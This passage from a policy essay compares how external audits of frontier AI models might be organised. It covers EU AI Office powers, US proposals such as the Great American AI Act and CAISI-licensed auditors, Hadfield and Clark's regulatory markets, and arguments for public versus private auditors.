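The Commission's AI Office, a public regulator, checks the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can alert it to dangers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office doesn't have to test every model before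 release, so a developer may never face an outside examiner chosen by the Commission.

### Promises and drafts in Washington

The voluntary accord that President Trump announced in September 2026 is the weakest of these arrangements. A developer that broke its pledge to work with an outside auditor would face bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. Only the developers made pledges, so an evaluator that missed a danger would not have broken one.

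The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would go much further. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license auditors, also called IVOs. Large developers would have to retain one to audit their compliance twice a year, and would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff.

According to the Assembly committee's summary, CAISI would review the audit results, refer problems to the Attorney General and publish overall findings. It could also suspend or revoke an auditor's licence. This improves on California's signed laws in one important respect, because a regulator that reads every report can compare auditors. If one auditor found serious problems in 2 per cent of its audits and the others in 15 per cent, CAISI would know to re-test that auditor's work first. But developers would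 still choose their auditors, so they might give the most work to the most lenient ones.

Anthropic's own proposal from the same month focuses on having evaluators publish a review of the developer's risk report. The review would state whether the evaluators disagreed with the report's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. Evaluators could criticise the company freely as long as they kept its secrets. The proposal also suggests government or pooled funding. The bills discussed in the autumn, such as the FRONTIER Act with its embedded evaluators, differ on where evaluators would be based and who would receive their reports.

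### Licensed private regulators

The idea behind several of these laws comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, while companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Their proposal has four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
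2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve it.
3. Every AI company covered must buy the services of one of them.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose companies fall short.

Private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to achieve the outcome. The vigilant incentives described earlier were designed for this kind of market.

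Scholl, a critic of such markets, objects that competing auditors will favour speed and low cost. If each day of delay costs a developer $2 million, an auditor that finishes three weeks sooner saves it $42 million, 84 times a $500,000 fee. The Senate Judiciary Committee similarly warned that the first version of SB 813 could lead to a "race to the bottom" among certifiers.

The best reply is that a fast audit isn't always a poor one. An auditor that runs forty attempts at once on forty computers finishes sooner than one that runs them in turn, and finds just as much. Competition of this kind would give the public faster audits of the same quality. An auditor that saved time by running only ten attempts would miss far more, and the government could take away its licence.

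That reply depends on the government noticing which private regulators are bad. It can do this for frequent harms, such as car accidents or fraud, because a bad regulator's record soon looks different from a good one's. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so the government would have to judge private regulators by re-testing the models they approved. That would require much of the expertise it hired them to provide. But repeating a test is easier than inventing one, so the government could need fewer experts than if it did everything itself.

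A market also needs enough regulators that companies can switch to another when one loses its licence. Fathom told the Senate committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. If three regulators serve the whole industry, closing one leaves on average a third of the work without an examiner, so the government may hesitate to close it, as it might with one of the four large accounting firms.

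Fathom's version is voluntary, unlike Hadfield and Clark's. A developer that expects to fail an audit can choose not to request one, so the riskiest companies may stay out of the scheme. Fathom's supporters argue that technology changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts can revise their standards more quickly. A voluntary scheme can also start before legislators agree on a mandate, and may later help developers comply with one. For example, developers in Illinois could meet the 2028 audit requirement by hiring an organisation that California had designated.

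Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised Newsom in November. If California adopted their idea of assigning auditors, private regulators would no longer compete for developers. They could still compete for assignments if the state gave the most work to the most accurate regulators, but the state would first have to measure their accuracy.

### The case for public auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compares audits in nine industries to decide who should audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that need access to a model's internals, because the danger is great, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors, supervised by public bodies, could check companies' management and security and test models from the outside. The study estimates that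 a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. If five developers each released four major models a year, and six people spent eight weeks on each model, about 21 full-time staff could test them all. Only deeper or broader audits would need hundreds.

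A public auditor doesn't need developers' business and can more easily work with classified information, for example when testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons. But it depends on politicians for its budget. The Institute criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI tests models before release but can't block them, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. If CAISI can finish only 12 of 20 tests in time, eight models are released untested, and CAISI chooses which eight, so it could enforce the rules selectively. A government could also weaken the scheme by cutting staff, without changing the law.

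Public bodies aren't necessarily more competent either, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring-algorithm law showed. Governments also struggle to match what developers pay. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have given standard-setting to a seven-member commission, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand every field that uses AI. In response, the signed law provides for working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose one another's weaknesses, but they also share an interest in standards they can all easily meet.

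Another argument for private auditors is that victims may find it easier to get compensation from them. TÜV Rheinland had to pay women whose implants it had certified, whereas American courts often protect public regulators from liability when they miss a danger. A legislature that wanted public audits could set up a compensation fund or require developers to carry enough insurance.

The two sides' proposals overlap. Stein and colleagues want private auditors to do much of the work, and Hadfield and Clark want a government that can judge and dismiss those auditors. A state could test for the gravest dangers itself, assign the other tests to private evaluators, and repeat a sample of those tests. Someone outside the agency would have to repeat a sample of the state's own tests. California's State Auditor can already demand an agency's records, but to repeat tests it would also need a legal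 right to the stored copy of the developer's model. Neither of the laws signed in September provides that right.
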